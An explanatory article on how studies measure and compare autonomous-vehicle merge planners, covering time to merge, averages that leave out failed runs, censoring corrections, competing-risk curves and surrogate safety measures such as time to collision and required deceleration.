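
Saxena and colleagues measure time to merge from the start of a run to its successful end, so the looser success condition they set for the rival planner affects its times as well as its success rates. With aggressive drivers in stop-and-go traffic, the learned planner averaged 17.99 seconds and the rival 29.32, a difference of about 11 seconds. If the learned planner's time includes its five-second hold, as the definition implies, it entered the lane after about 13 seconds, and its lead was closer to 16 seconds.

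### Predicted times

Planners also predict how long a car will take to reach the merge point, which is easy to confuse with the measured time. For each path it considers, the SMART-Merge planner from Mohammadnejad and colleagues finds the place where the ego vehicle and another car could collide. It predicts when each would get there, T_ego and T_obs, and adds a penalty proportional to

1 / |T_ego − T_obs|.

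This term is 2 if the two cars would arrive after 4 and 4.5 seconds, and 0.5 if they would arrive after 4 and 6 seconds. The planner is therefore more likely to choose paths on which the cars arrive further apart in time.

The planner keeps updating these predictions during a run, but the time to merge is a single measurement, known only once the merge is over. Predicted and measured times can differ widely. For example, a planner that keeps putting off the merge may spend 20 seconds predicting that it will arrive in four seconds, and the measured time will then be at least 24 seconds.

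### What the time adds to a success rate

Time to merge is most useful for comparing planners that succeed equally often. In the 50 cases with varied traffic density, the full SMART-Merge planner and the version without the penalty for staying on the ramp both succeeded every time. The full planner took 29.29 seconds to merge on average, while the version without the penalty took 36.91.

Time to merge can also show that a task is getting harder before any run fails. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2023) reports 200 test merges by a planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, with varying traffic density and probability that other drivers would yield. All 200 merges succeeded, so the success rate was the same in every condition. Most merges took less than nine seconds, but they generally took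 longer in denser traffic, and less time on average when drivers were more likely to yield.

A third use is to estimate how much ramp is left for a second attempt. If the merge lane has length L and the car averages speed v between the soft nose and the merge, the remaining length is

L − vT.

On a 256-metre merge lane at 25 metres per second, a car that merges after four seconds has 156 metres of lane left. That is about six seconds of driving, enough to abandon the attempt and try again. After eight seconds it has 56 metres left, or just over two seconds, which is less than the three seconds that Liu and colleagues allow for the sideways movement alone. This calculation works only if timing starts at the soft nose and the study reports speed. Neither would be needed if the study recorded where the car crossed the line.

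### The SMART-Merge experiments

SMART-Merge is a lattice planner. This type became popular after a team used one to win the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars. SMART-Merge lays a grid of points over the road ahead, with five positions across each lane, and joins them with smooth curves. It combines each curve with several possible accelerations, adds up penalties for each resulting path, and follows the path with the lowest total. The penalties are for sharp bends, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt), departures from the desired speed, sudden changes of plan and closeness to other cars. Mohammadnejad and colleagues run it on a single processor core because computers in cars have limited power.

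They added two parts for forced merging. The first is the merge cost. Let D be the sideways distance from a point on the path to the middle of the main lane, and w the width of that lane. The cost per metre driven is

- mD if D is less than w/2, so that the point lies in the main lane;
- c + m′D if D is w/2 or more, so that the point is still on the ramp.

The constant c is large, and m′ is at least as large as m. With invented values of m = m′ = 1 and c = 10, a path one metre off the centre of the main lane adds a penalty of 1 per metre travelled. A path down the middle of the ramp, 3.5 metres away, adds 13.5 per metre. Another 20 metres on the ramp would then add 270 to the total, which strongly favours leaving the ramp unless other penalties outweigh it.

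The second part is a rule for the desired speed, based on the car ahead on the ramp and the lead and following vehicles in the target lane. For a slower car ahead, at distance d and speed u, the rule calculates

α = [d − (v − u)²/(2a)] / v,

where v is the ego vehicle's speed and a is its braking limit. This is roughly the headway that would remain after the ego vehicle had slowed to match the car ahead. A similar formula covers a faster car behind, with the ego vehicle speeding up instead. The smallest α determines the desired speed.

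For example, suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 22 m/s. The lead vehicle is 25 m ahead at 20 m/s, and the following vehicle is 20 m behind at 26 m/s. If braking and acceleration are both limited to 2 m/s², α is 1.09 seconds for the lead vehicle and 0.62 seconds for the following one. The following vehicle is the more urgent problem, so the ego vehicle should speed up. If no other car is close enough to matter, the desired speed is the speed limit.

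The researchers tested the planner in two sets of simulations. The first had 160 cases drawn from recordings of real traffic at eight American on-ramps. Holley, D'sa and colleagues surveyed 50,000 on-ramps, chose eight representative ones and recorded the traffic with roadside laser sensors (*Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, 2024). The second set had 50 cases, with denser and sparser traffic in which drivers made little room for the ego vehicle. Planner A used the speed limit instead of the speed rule, and planner B had no merge cost.

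| | Full planner | A: no speed rule | B: no merge cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **160 cases from recorded traffic** | | | |
| Success rate | 100% | 88.75% | 98.75% |
| Average merge time | 13.24 s | 14.71 s | 15.96 s |
| Maximum braking | 0.94 m/s² | 1.61 m/s² | 1.27 m/s² |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 1.23 m/s² | 1.85 m/s² | 1.45 m/s² |
| Maximum forward jerk | 2.35 m/s³ | 3.83 m/s³ | 2.94 m/s³ |
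| **50 cases with varied density** | | | |
| Success rate | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Average merge time | 29.29 s | 32.04 s | 36.91 s |
| Maximum braking | 0.97 m/s² | 1.77 m/s² | 1.52 m/s² |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 1.18 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² | 1.31 m/s² |
| Maximum forward jerk | 2.41 m/s³ | 3.97 m/s³ | 3.01 m/s³ |

The speed rule mainly affects whether the car merges. Without it, 18 of the 160 runs in the first set and 12 of the 50 in the second failed, while the average time to merge rose by about a tenth. Removing the merge cost mainly delayed the merge, adding 2.7 seconds to the average in the first set and 7.6 seconds in the second. Only two of those 210 runs failed, few enough to be chance.

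Average time alone would rank planner A above planner B in both sets, although A failed far more often, so the comparison also needs the success rate. The paper does not say whether A's averages include its failed runs.

The average also doesn't show how the delay was spread across the 50 cases. Planner B might have been 7.6 seconds slower every time, or it might have matched the full planner in 42 cases and got stuck for about 48 extra seconds in the other eight. Getting stuck like that would be a serious fault, while a uniform 7.6-second delay would be a mild nuisance. Because all three planners faced the same cases, the researchers could have settled this by publishing the difference for each case.

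The full planner's average time to merge more than doubled between the two sets, from 13.24 to 29.29 seconds. Denser traffic probably explains part of this, but the speeds and the drivers' willingness to yield also changed. The paper gives a single average for all 50 cases, so it doesn't show how much longer merging takes as the gaps shrink.

The averages also do not show how much ramp was left, because the paper does not state when timing starts or stops. At 55 km/h, the speed the traffic aimed for in the second set, a car covers about 450 metres in 29.29 seconds, well beyond the end of a 256-metre merge lane. Either timing started long before the soft nose or the ego vehicle moved slowly for much of the time.

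Since both alternatives are weakened versions of the same planner, the experiment is good evidence of what each part contributes, but not of how SMART-Merge compares with a planner of a different design. The researchers also used the planner to drive a real car on a closed track among human drivers, but they report no merge times for it.

### Rewarding a planner for its test score

The merge cost penalises the planner for every metre it stays on the ramp, and the test then measures how soon it leaves. As one would expect, the planner merges sooner with this cost than without it. Other studies have the same circularity. The planner in the Michigan study by Li and colleagues chooses paths that minimise travel time while avoiding collisions, and the program that Saxena and colleagues trained gets a point for every step it spends in the target lane.

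A planner could reduce its average time to merge by driving badly, for example by braking hard and swerving into the first opening. This would look like progress in a table of merge times.

The acceleration and jerk figures are good evidence for the full planner, because the merge cost does not reward smooth driving. Compared with planner B, the full planner's maximum braking was 26 percent lower in the first set and 36 percent lower in the second. Its forward jerk was about 20 percent lower in both, and its sideways acceleration was also lower. Planner B drove less smoothly even though it had the same penalty for jerk and no extra incentive to merge quickly, perhaps because a car that merges late has less room to adjust its speed.

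This makes it unlikely that SMART-Merge gained its time through harsh driving. But the figures describe only the ego vehicle's movements, so they could miss other problems, such as a smooth merge into a gap so small that the driver behind has to brake. The paper also does not specify whether each maximum is the highest value in any run or an average of the peaks from all runs, and an average could hide a few violent merges.

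A stronger test would vary the size of the merge cost and plot the average time to merge against braking, both by the ego vehicle and by the car behind it. If the time kept falling without more braking, the gain would be real. At some point, saving more time would presumably require harder braking, and a designer would want to stop before that. The same plot would allow a fairer comparison with planners from other groups, which may be slower only because their designers put less weight on speed.

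### How long human drivers take

The Tongji study by Li and colleagues is the most useful benchmark because it states exactly when timing starts and stops. It covers 3,943 merges at four German on-ramps, each timed from the soft nose until the vehicle's centre crossed the line. Drivers took 3.3 seconds on average when the only nearby car in the target lane was ahead of them, and 4.2 seconds when there was one ahead and one behind. Drivers who let a car from behind pass and then merged between it and the next one took the longest, averaging 6.3 seconds. They also used the most road, 68 percent of the available length, compared with 46 percent for ordinary merges between two cars.

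These averages give cars, trucks and vans equal weight, although most of the vehicles were cars. Cars merging between two others took 2.4 to 5.0 seconds on average, depending on the site. Traffic was light in those merges. The outer lane carried about 560 vehicles an hour before the merge area, or one every 6.5 seconds, compared with one every 0.8 seconds in Schester and Ortiz's tests. The figures therefore describe ordinary merging more than forced merging.

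People take much longer to merge when the time is measured differently. In *Drivers’ Visual Characteristics when Merging onto or Exiting an Urban Expressway*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2016) followed ten drivers on an expressway in Tianjin, China. The drivers took 9 to 16 seconds over the last 150 metres before the entrance and another 8 to 12 seconds over the 100 metres in which they merged. Heavier traffic significantly changed the approach time but not the merge time. Timing from the entrance would have missed most of the effect of traffic, which is another reason to report the time from an earlier starting point as well.

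SMART-Merge's time of 13.24 seconds is about three times the German average for merging between two cars, but less than the combined 17 to 28 seconds for the two stages in Tianjin. Without knowing when SMART-Merge's timing starts and stops, nobody can say whether the planner is slower or faster than a person.

In the Michigan study, Li and colleagues also compared their planner directly with human drivers. For each of 75 filmed merges, they started the simulated car at the human driver's position and speed on the ramp. They report that it merged faster than the people did, taking under five seconds in 64 cases. If they timed each merge until the car reached the middle of the lane, the lane change itself took four of those seconds, and the planner spent less than a second waiting in most cases.

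Merging faster than a person doesn't necessarily mean merging better, because the filmed drivers had no reason to minimise their time. *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* (2024) describes German drivers who merge near the start, middle or end of the lane. It treats this as a difference in preference, with some pushing in early and others yielding to wait for a safer gap. Other drivers merge late because they have to. In the recordings behind *Vehicle game lane-changing mechanism and strategy evolution based on trajectory data*, drivers crossed 57 metres after the soft nose on average, but some needed up to 137 metres, often because drivers in the main lane had not made room.

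## Average merge times that leave out the failed merges

A car that never merges has no merge time, so researchers must either leave failed runs out of the average or assign them a time. Several studies leave them out. Their averages describe only the merges the planner completed, which may be the easy ones.

Suppose two planners are tested on the same 100 merges, 20 easy and 80 hard. Planner A takes 8 seconds for each easy merge and fails every hard one. Planner B takes 7 seconds for each easy merge and 20 for each hard one. Averaged over completed merges, A's time is 8 seconds and B's is 17.4. A looks more than twice as fast, although B completes 80 more merges and is faster in all 20 that A completes.

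### A crowded road with a dead end

The dense-traffic benchmark that Saxena and colleagues published in 2019 shows this effect in real results. It is too old to show how well current planners merge, and it tests a slow lane change rather than a merge from a highway ramp. Its motivating example is a driver who must change lanes before an intersection to turn left.

The researchers put 60 cars on a three-lane road. Every 0.2 seconds, each driver who notices another car edging into the lane decides at random whether to slow down for it. The probability depends on how cooperative the driver is. The researchers tested cooperative, aggressive and mixed drivers, first in steady traffic and then with half the cars repeatedly stopping and starting. They report running each planner 100 times in each setting.

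Their own planner, the learned policy, is a neural network with about 120,000 parameters. It receives the positions, speeds and headings of cars up to 50 metres ahead and behind, and adjusts the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering. They compared it with the best two of 50 variants of the simple predictive controller described earlier, which brakes fully if it finds a collision in the part of its path it checks. Both variants plan a six-second path into the target lane and assume that other cars will hold their speed. One, called the 3-second checker here, checks the first 3 seconds of its path, and the other, the 1.5-second checker, checks the first 1.5 seconds.

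The remaining planner, a forecasting planner, comes from *Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Maneuver in Dense Traffic based on Model Predictive Control* (Bae, Saxena and colleagues, 2019). It uses a neural network to predict how nearby drivers will move in response to the self-driving car. At each step it compares 32 random sequences of steering and acceleration, discards those that would bring the car too close to another, and follows the beginning of the best one.

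The table gives each planner's success rate and its average time to merge in successful runs.

| Other drivers | 3-second checker | 1.5-second checker | Forecasting planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady traffic** | | | | |
| Cooperative | 28.43%, 19.64 s | 35.98%, 14.33 s | no figures | 90%, 11.66 s |
| Mixed | 30.61%, 14.78 s | 23.76%, 11.68 s | no figures | 90.5%, 11.10 s |
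| Aggressive | 22.73%, 14.72 s | 17.58%, 10.71 s | no figures | 87%, 11.51 s |
| **Stop-and-go traffic** | | | | |
| Cooperative | 23.44%, 16.54 s | 25.95%, 14.69 s | 99%, 23.97 s | 85.5%, 16.40 s |
| Mixed | 21.43%, 19.88 s | 21.62%, 8.43 s | 97%, 25.76 s | 87%, 18.02 s |
| Aggressive | 20.21%, 14.54 s | 20.63%, 8.71 s | 81%, 29.32 s | 80%, 17.99 s |

With mixed drivers in stop-and-go traffic, the 1.5-second checker took 8.43 seconds on average to merge, less than half the learned policy's time, but it failed in almost four runs out of five. If its times include the five seconds a car had to stay in the lane, it entered the lane after 3.4 seconds on average. Most of its successes were therefore probably runs in which a neighbouring driver made room almost at once. When nobody did, it usually failed, and the average excluded the run.

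In steady traffic, the same controller's average merge time fell from 14.33 to 10.71 seconds as the drivers went from cooperative to aggressive, while its success rate fell by half. The average may have fallen because merges that would have been slow became failures, but there were few enough successes that chance could also explain the change.

Saxena and colleagues say they calculated times only from successful runs, and they call the checkers' success rates "abysmal". Their paper as a whole is not misleading, but anyone who copied only the times into another comparison would rank the planners wrongly.

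### Charging each failure the time limit

A simple correction is to charge every failed run the full time limit. If p is the success rate, T the average time in successful runs and τ the limit, the corrected average is

pT + (1 − p)τ.

For the 1.5-second checker with mixed drivers in stop-and-go traffic, this is 0.2162 × 8.43 + 0.7838 × 40, or 33.2 seconds. The table gives the results for all four planners in that setting. Its last column counts each failed merge as ten times the time limit. This penalty is common in research on choosing the fastest program for a problem; *Run2Survive* (2020), for example, uses it.

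| Planner | Successes only | Each failure charged 40 s | Each failure charged 400 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-second checker | 8.4 s | 33.2 s | 315.3 s |
| Learned policy | 18.0 s | 20.9 s | 67.7 s |
| 3-second checker | 19.9 s | 35.7 s | 318.5 s |
| Forecasting planner | 25.8 s | 26.2 s | 37.0 s |

Counting each failed merge as 40 seconds drops the 1.5-second checker from first place to third. It would rank below the learned policy at any value above about 21 seconds. A car still waiting when the run ends has already waited 40 seconds, so any value low enough to reverse that order would understate its wait.

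The ranking of the learned policy and the forecasting planner is much less certain. The learned policy is quicker but fails more often, so the forecasting planner ranks higher if the penalty for each failure is more than about 93 seconds.

Whether 93 seconds is a large penalty for a failed run depends on how the run failed, because a collision is worse than a 40-second delay. Bae and colleagues saw no collisions in their simulations, so the forecasting planner's failures were cars stuck in their lane. Saxena and colleagues do not say how many of the learned policy's failures were collisions. Even at these low speeds, most drivers would accept a ten-minute delay to avoid a crash. If a collision counts as ten minutes of delay and only one run in 100 ended in one, the learned policy's average would rise to 26.5 seconds, slightly longer than the forecasting planner's 26.2.

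The learned policy's times also appear to include the five-second hold, which the forecasting planner did not have to complete. Subtracting those five seconds from the learned policy's successful runs lowers its corrected average to 16.5 seconds and widens its lead.

The planners may not have faced the same traffic. The forecasting planner's results exactly match those in Bae and colleagues, and that paper describes no stop-and-go drivers. The ending lane in that paper is also 50 metres long, whereas the dead end in the other experiment was 5 to 40 metres ahead of the car. The forecasting planner may therefore have had an easier task. If so, neither the original nor the corrected averages are a fair comparison between it and the learned policy.

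Bae and colleagues do not specify which runs they averaged, so their mean times may already include the failures. A version of their planner that assumed constant speeds succeeded in 48 percent of runs among aggressive drivers, with a mean time of 35.24 seconds and a standard deviation of 6.12. If that mean covers only successes, most of them must have come just before the 40-second limit. If it also counts the stranded runs at 40 seconds each, the successes averaged about 30 seconds, which seems more likely. The forecasting planner's mean of 25.76 seconds would then need no correction, and the corrected figure of 26.2 seconds would count its failures twice. The difference is too small to change the planners' order.

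### When leaving out failures matters

The correction adds (1 − p)(τ − T) to an average, which comes to 24.7 seconds for the 1.5-second checker and 2.9 seconds for the learned policy. It adds nothing when every run succeeds, as in the 200 simulated merges by Li and colleagues at Michigan.

*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) leaves runs with a safety violation out of its average merge times. With at least a modest amount of computation, all but one of its planners had violations in fewer than 5 percent of runs. If a planner fails in 5 percent of runs and averages 20 seconds in the rest, counting each failed run as 40 seconds raises its average by only one second. The exception was a planner that assumed every other driver had a normal driving style. It drove more dangerously, so its average leaves out more runs.

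Leaving out failures also cannot reverse a ranking when one planner both succeeds more often and merges faster when it succeeds. Counting each failure as the same time limit for both planners can widen or narrow that planner's lead but cannot eliminate it. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), volunteers used a keyboard to steer a simulated car that had to change lanes near an automated one. They merged significantly faster when the automated car gave some weight to their goals than when it considered only its own, and they failed less often, in 4.3 percent of trials compared with 8.3 percent. The study timed only successful merges, but counting failures this way would not reverse the result.

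The same study tested an automated car that considered only the human driver's goals. That car failed to reach its own lane in 52.2 percent of trials, so its average merge time covers fewer than half of them.

Knaup and colleagues applied the correction to their own results, using distance instead of time. They drove small model cars through a merge zone about 15 metres long, where only one of two other cars would make room. Each planner had 12 trials. A planner that did not probe the other drivers' intentions merged in seven of them (58 percent), and the researchers counted each failure as 15 metres. Its average merge distance was 10.5 metres, compared with 7.1 for an earlier probing planner that never failed. Without the failures, its average would have been about 7.3 metres, almost the same as the probing planner's.

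### Waiting times that the test cuts short

Statisticians call a measurement "censored" when observation stops before the event happens. *SATzilla* (2011), a paper on choosing between problem-solving programs, explains that the methods for handling such data grew out of actuarial work. An actuary estimating how long people live has records of people who died and the current ages of people still alive. Someone alive at 70 has a lifespan of at least 70 years, and leaving that person out would make the estimate too low.

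A car that is still waiting after 40 seconds has a merge time of at least 40 seconds. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) similarly treats the time limit at which a program was stopped as a lower bound on the time it needed. Ignoring such runs or counting the limit as their true time makes the average too low, according to *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021).

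The restricted mean time avoids guessing what would have happened after the limit. It is the average time that a car spends without having merged during the first τ seconds. To calculate it, take each successful run's merge time if it is below τ, take τ for every other run, and average the results. If F(t) is the share of runs that have merged by time t, the restricted mean is the area above that curve:

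R(τ) = ∫₀^τ [1 − F(t)] dt.

This gives the same number as the correction above, but with a narrower meaning. The 1.5-second checker's 33.2 seconds means that, on average, the controller spent 33.2 of the first 40 seconds without having completed a merge. It is not an estimate of how long the controller would eventually take to merge.

Two restricted means are comparable only if they use the same τ. A study with a 100-second limit can be compared with one that stops at 40 seconds by treating every merge after 40 seconds as unfinished at that point. This requires the merge time for each run, because an overall average does not show how many merges came later.

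### Curves that keep collisions separate

A collision needs different treatment from a timeout, because a car that is still waiting when the test stops might have merged if given more time. A crash rules out the merge, so statisticians call it a competing outcome.

Suppose 40 of 100 cars merge after 10 seconds, 20 crash after 11 seconds, 20 merge after 20 seconds, and the last 20 are still waiting when the test ends at 40 seconds.

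| Time | Merged | Collided | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 11 s | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 20 s | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 s | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Treating the crashed cars as cut-off runs would make the usual method for censored data overestimate the share of cars that merged. The method assumes that cars removed from observation would have done as well as those that remained. Half of the 40 cars still waiting after the crashes went on to merge, so the method would in effect count half of the 20 crashed cars as merged too. The estimate would be 70 percent instead of the true 60 percent.

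Plotting the three shares against time avoids this error because they add up to 100 percent. Readers can also apply their own deadline to the plot. In the example, a 15-second deadline would cut the success rate from 60 to 40 percent without changing the collision rate. The average over successes alone is 13.3 seconds, while the restricted mean over 40 seconds is 24 seconds.

The curve also gives a median, the time by which half of all runs have merged, without requiring a penalty for failures. In the example, it is 20 seconds. The 1.5-second checker merged in only 21.62 percent of runs, so it has no median within the time limit, which is more informative than an average of 8.43 seconds.

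Some studies already report the final share of runs that ended in each outcome. *Learning-Aided Warmstart of Model Predictive Control in Uncertain Fast-Changing Traffic* (2023) sorts 100 simulated highway merges into successes, collisions and cars stuck in the entrance lane. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* tests each planner in 1,000 scenarios and counts collisions separately from cars that fail to reach a point 50 metres past the merge within 50 seconds. If these studies also reported when each run ended, readers could draw the full curves.

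### Comparing only the cases that every planner solved

Researchers can also compare times on the same merges. They give every planner the same starting positions and the same drivers, discard every case in which any planner failed, and calculate the difference in time for each remaining case. In the invented example at the start, this leaves the 20 easy merges, and the comparison correctly shows B to be one second faster.

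This comparison removes the bias from averaging different cases, but it doesn't measure how the planners perform on the cases it discards. Those include all 80 hard merges, where B had its main advantage. For the 2019 experiment, a comparison that included the 1.5-second checker could use at most about 22 percent of the cases with mixed drivers in stop-and-go traffic, and those would probably be the easiest ones.

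The weakest planner in the study also determines which cases remain. Adding one that fails often can change the measured difference between two others, even though neither drives differently. It is better to compare planners two at a time and report how many cases both solved, only one solved, and neither solved.

Random behaviour by the other drivers complicates the matching, because two runs that begin identically can still differ if a driver yields in only one of them. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating each starting situation several times with each planner.

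### Which runs are in the average

All these corrections require knowing how many runs there were and which ones the average covers. Saxena and colleagues state 100 runs, which can only give whole percentages, so the 1.5-second checker's success rate of 21.62 percent cannot come from 100 runs. It fits 8 successes in 37 runs, 16 in 74 or 24 in 111. The learned policy's rates of 85.5 and 90.5 percent would fit 200 runs.

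The 8.43-second average is less reliable if it comes from fewer successful merges. The successful merge times have a standard deviation of 8.46 seconds, so the standard error of the average is about 3 seconds with 8 successes and 1.7 seconds with 24. This uncertainty has less effect on the corrected average because the successful runs have only about 22 percent of the weight.

Readers can sometimes infer from published numbers how researchers treated the failures. For example, Mohammadnejad and colleagues report an average of 14.71 seconds for the SMART-Merge version without a speed rule, which failed in 18 of 160 runs. If this average counted each failure as the full 100 seconds, the other 142 runs would have averaged 3.9 seconds, compared with 13.24 for the full planner. That is implausible, so the researchers probably left the failures out or counted only the time until each run ended.

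Mustafa and colleagues state that they used 20 runs, but their adjacent-lane merge rates fit 16. The rates of 75, 37.5, 56.25, 62.5 and 56.25 percent correspond to 12, 6, 9, 10 and 9 merges out of 16. All the rates in their other two scenarios fit 20 runs, and they do not explain the difference.

If four runs are missing for each planner, the probing planner's true success rate is between 60 percent (if all four failed) and 80 percent (if all four succeeded). The predict-then-plan version's rate is between 30 and 50 percent, so the probing planner is ahead of it in every case. Its lead over the next best version, whose rate is between 50 and 70 percent, is less certain because their ranges overlap.

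The paper also does not specify whether the adjacent-lane merge times include failed runs. If they cover only successes, the probing planner's average of 11.80 seconds comes from 12 merges and the predict-then-plan version's average of 13.03 seconds comes from 6. The probing planner had both the highest merge rate and the shortest time in that scenario, so assigning the same time to every failed run would leave it in first place. The choice of assigned time matters more in the on-ramp scenario, because the two versions with the shortest average times there also collided most often.

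## Safety margins that merge time does not show

In the on-ramp runs by Mustafa and colleagues, the fastest planner took an average of 7.49 seconds to merge and hit another car in 4 of its 20 runs. The probing planner took 0.79 seconds longer on average and had no collisions.

Besides the probing and predict-then-plan versions, the researchers tested three planners that account for other drivers' reactions less fully. The last-plan version forecasts how drivers will react, but only to the path it chose a moment earlier. The single-forecast version evaluates every candidate path but uses only each driver's most likely reaction. The fixed-odds version uses several possible reactions but doesn't update their probabilities as it forecasts further ahead.

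| Planner | Average time to merge | Runs with a collision | Average distance from the other car after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-forecast | 7.49 s | 20% | 7.73 m |
| Last-plan | 7.84 s | 25% | 7.14 m |
| Probing | 8.28 s | 0% | 6.98 m |
| Fixed-odds | 9.13 s | 15% | 7.84 m |
| Predict-then-plan | 11.5 s | 10% | 14.8 m |

The researchers gave all five planners the same penalty for collision risk, so the fast ones were not set to take more chances. They attribute the crashes of the single-forecast, last-plan and fixed-odds versions to optimistic predictions about the approaching driver. Those predictions probably also saved time, because a planner that predicts drivers will yield has less reason to wait. If the averages include the crashed runs, some crashes may also have lowered them by ending runs early.

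A long merge time did not guarantee safety either. Predict-then-plan overestimated the risk and took the longest to merge, yet it still collided in two of its 20 runs. Among the four planners other than the probing planner, collisions mostly became rarer as merge times rose, so slowing a planner down may make it somewhat safer. But the probing planner merged faster than two of those planners and had fewer collisions than all four. With 20 runs per planner, some of these differences could be due to chance.

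### What a faster merge costs in collisions

The 2025 study by Li and colleagues at Hunan University compared planners at higher speeds, with 400 runs at each traffic density. The conventional lattice planner merged fastest. In dense traffic it took 10.44 seconds on average and had a collision rate of 0.012, or about five crashes. The researchers' planner took 11.87 seconds and had a collision rate of 0.003, or about one crash.

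The planner uses reinforcement learning with a limit on its expected total cost. Before taking each action, it predicts where the cars will be five steps later, and if it predicts a collision, it chooses a safer action instead. If another car is alongside in the target lane, the planner slows down and looks for another opportunity, which may be one reason it takes longer to merge.

The table also includes PPO, a widely used learning method without such a constraint.

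| Planner | Dense traffic | Medium traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 10.44 s, 1.2% collisions | 10.12 s, 1.0% | 9.93 s, 2.7% |
| Constrained learning | 11.87 s, 0.3% | 11.46 s, 0.5% | 10.96 s, 0.5% |
| PPO | 12.36 s, 0.3% | 11.62 s, 1.8% | 10.95 s, 0.8% |

In dense traffic, the lattice planner saved 1.43 seconds per merge compared with the constrained planner. Over 400 merges, it saved 572 seconds but had about four more crashes, which is less than two and a half minutes saved per extra crash. In light traffic, it saved about 46 seconds per extra crash.

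Surprisingly, the lattice planner crashed most often in light traffic. The paper's printed formula for the spacing between cars gives the widest gaps to the traffic labelled dense, so either the formula is misprinted or the labels are swapped. Every planner took longest to merge in the traffic labelled dense, which suggests that the error is in the formula.

In medium traffic, PPO was the slowest planner and crashed most often, in about seven of 400 runs, although the researchers had trained it at that density. They also tested four versions of their own planner, adding one feature at a time. In dense traffic, the slowest version took 12.33 seconds to merge and the fastest took 11.59, and each crashed about four times.

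Researchers could vary each planner's caution, as with SMART-Merge's merge cost, and compare merge times at the same collision rate. The constrained planner's cost limit is already a suitable setting because it depends on the passenger's tolerance for risk and the density of traffic.

### Measures for runs without a crash

The constrained planner crashed in one of its 400 runs in dense traffic, and its collision rate does not distinguish among the other 399. Some of them may have left a comfortable gap, while others may have avoided a crash only because nobody braked. To tell them apart, researchers use surrogate safety measures, which gauge danger when no crash occurs. The approach began in studies of human traffic. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of several dozen such measures, credits General Motors with popularising it in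 1968.

Let d be the free road between the merging car's rear bumper and the front bumper of the car behind. Let v_F be the speed of the merging car, which is in front, and v_R the speed of the car behind. Five common measures are then:

- Minimum distance, the smallest value of d during the run: d_min = min d(t).
- Headway, the time the car behind needs to cover the free road: d / v_R.
- Time to collision, the time until the cars touch if both hold their speed: d / (v_R − v_F) if the car behind is faster, and infinite otherwise.
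- Post-encroachment time, the time between one car leaving a shared area and the other entering it: t_entry − t_exit.
- Required deceleration, the gentlest constant braking that lets the car behind avoid contact if the car in front holds its speed: (v_R − v_F)² / (2d) if the car behind is faster, and zero otherwise.

The last formula follows from the same reasoning as the distance needed to merge from a standstill. A car that is faster by Δv and brakes at b closes the gap by Δv²/(2b) before the speeds match. Setting this distance equal to d gives the required deceleration.

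Required deceleration is normally the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, but *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) and *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) leave out the 2. For a car 20 metres behind and 10 metres per second faster, their formula gives 5 m/s² instead of 2.5. The second paper counts a moment as critical when the result exceeds a threshold, and tries thresholds from 2 to 5 m/s², which correspond to actual braking of only 1 to 2.5 m/s². Readers therefore need to check the formula before comparing required decelerations from different studies.

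Minimum distance is the easiest of the five measures to understand, but it does not account for speed. Three metres is a headway of 1.5 seconds in a queue moving at 2 metres per second, but only 0.12 seconds at 25 metres per second. The distances in the on-ramp runs by Mustafa and colleagues have the same limitation. The probing planner's 6.98 metres is a headway of nearly three seconds at its average speed of 2.45 metres per second, but would be 0.28 seconds at 25 metres per second.

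### A close merge with an infinite time to collision

Suppose the ego vehicle enters 3 metres ahead of another car, with both travelling at 25 metres per second. The distance between them isn't shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, which are the safest possible values. But the headway is 0.12 seconds, less than a sixth of the 0.8 seconds that Schester and Ortiz called aggressive.

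The ego vehicle then brakes at 4 m/s², perhaps because traffic ahead has slowed, and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later. In that second, the ego vehicle slows by 4 metres per second and the gap between the cars shrinks from 3 metres to 1. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the car behind remains 4 metres per second faster and closes the last metre in a quarter of a second. They collide 1.25 seconds after the ego vehicle started braking.

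If the ego vehicle had not braked, this merge would have met most of the success rules compared earlier, even with the five-second hold that Saxena and colleagues require.

When two cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by the rear car's reaction time multiplied by the speed the front car loses. With a one-second reaction time, a 3-metre gap is enough only if the ego vehicle in front slows by less than 3 metres per second (11 km/h). If it brakes to a stop from 25 metres per second, the car behind needs a gap of 25 metres, which is a headway of one second. For a full stop from any speed, the headway must be at least as long as the reaction time.

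Required deceleration can take the braking into account. Westhofen and colleagues include a version for cars that are already speeding up or slowing down. If the car in front is braking at b, and is still moving when the speeds match, the car behind must brake at

b + (v_R − v_F)² / (2d).

In the example, this is 4 m/s² when the braking begins and 12 m/s² one second later, when the other driver reacts. The following table applies the same test to four merges. In each, the car behind starts at 25 m/s, and the last column gives the braking it needs after the ego vehicle has braked at 4 m/s² for one second.

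| Ego vehicle's speed at entry | Distance | Headway | Time to collision | Required deceleration at entry | Required deceleration after one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 3 m | 0.12 s | Infinite | 0 | 12 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 15 m | 0.6 s | 3 s | 0.8 m/s² | 9.1 m/s² |
| 27 m/s | 5 m | 0.2 s | Infinite | 0 | 4.4 m/s² |
| 25 m/s | 25 m | 1 s | Infinite | 0 | 4 m/s² |

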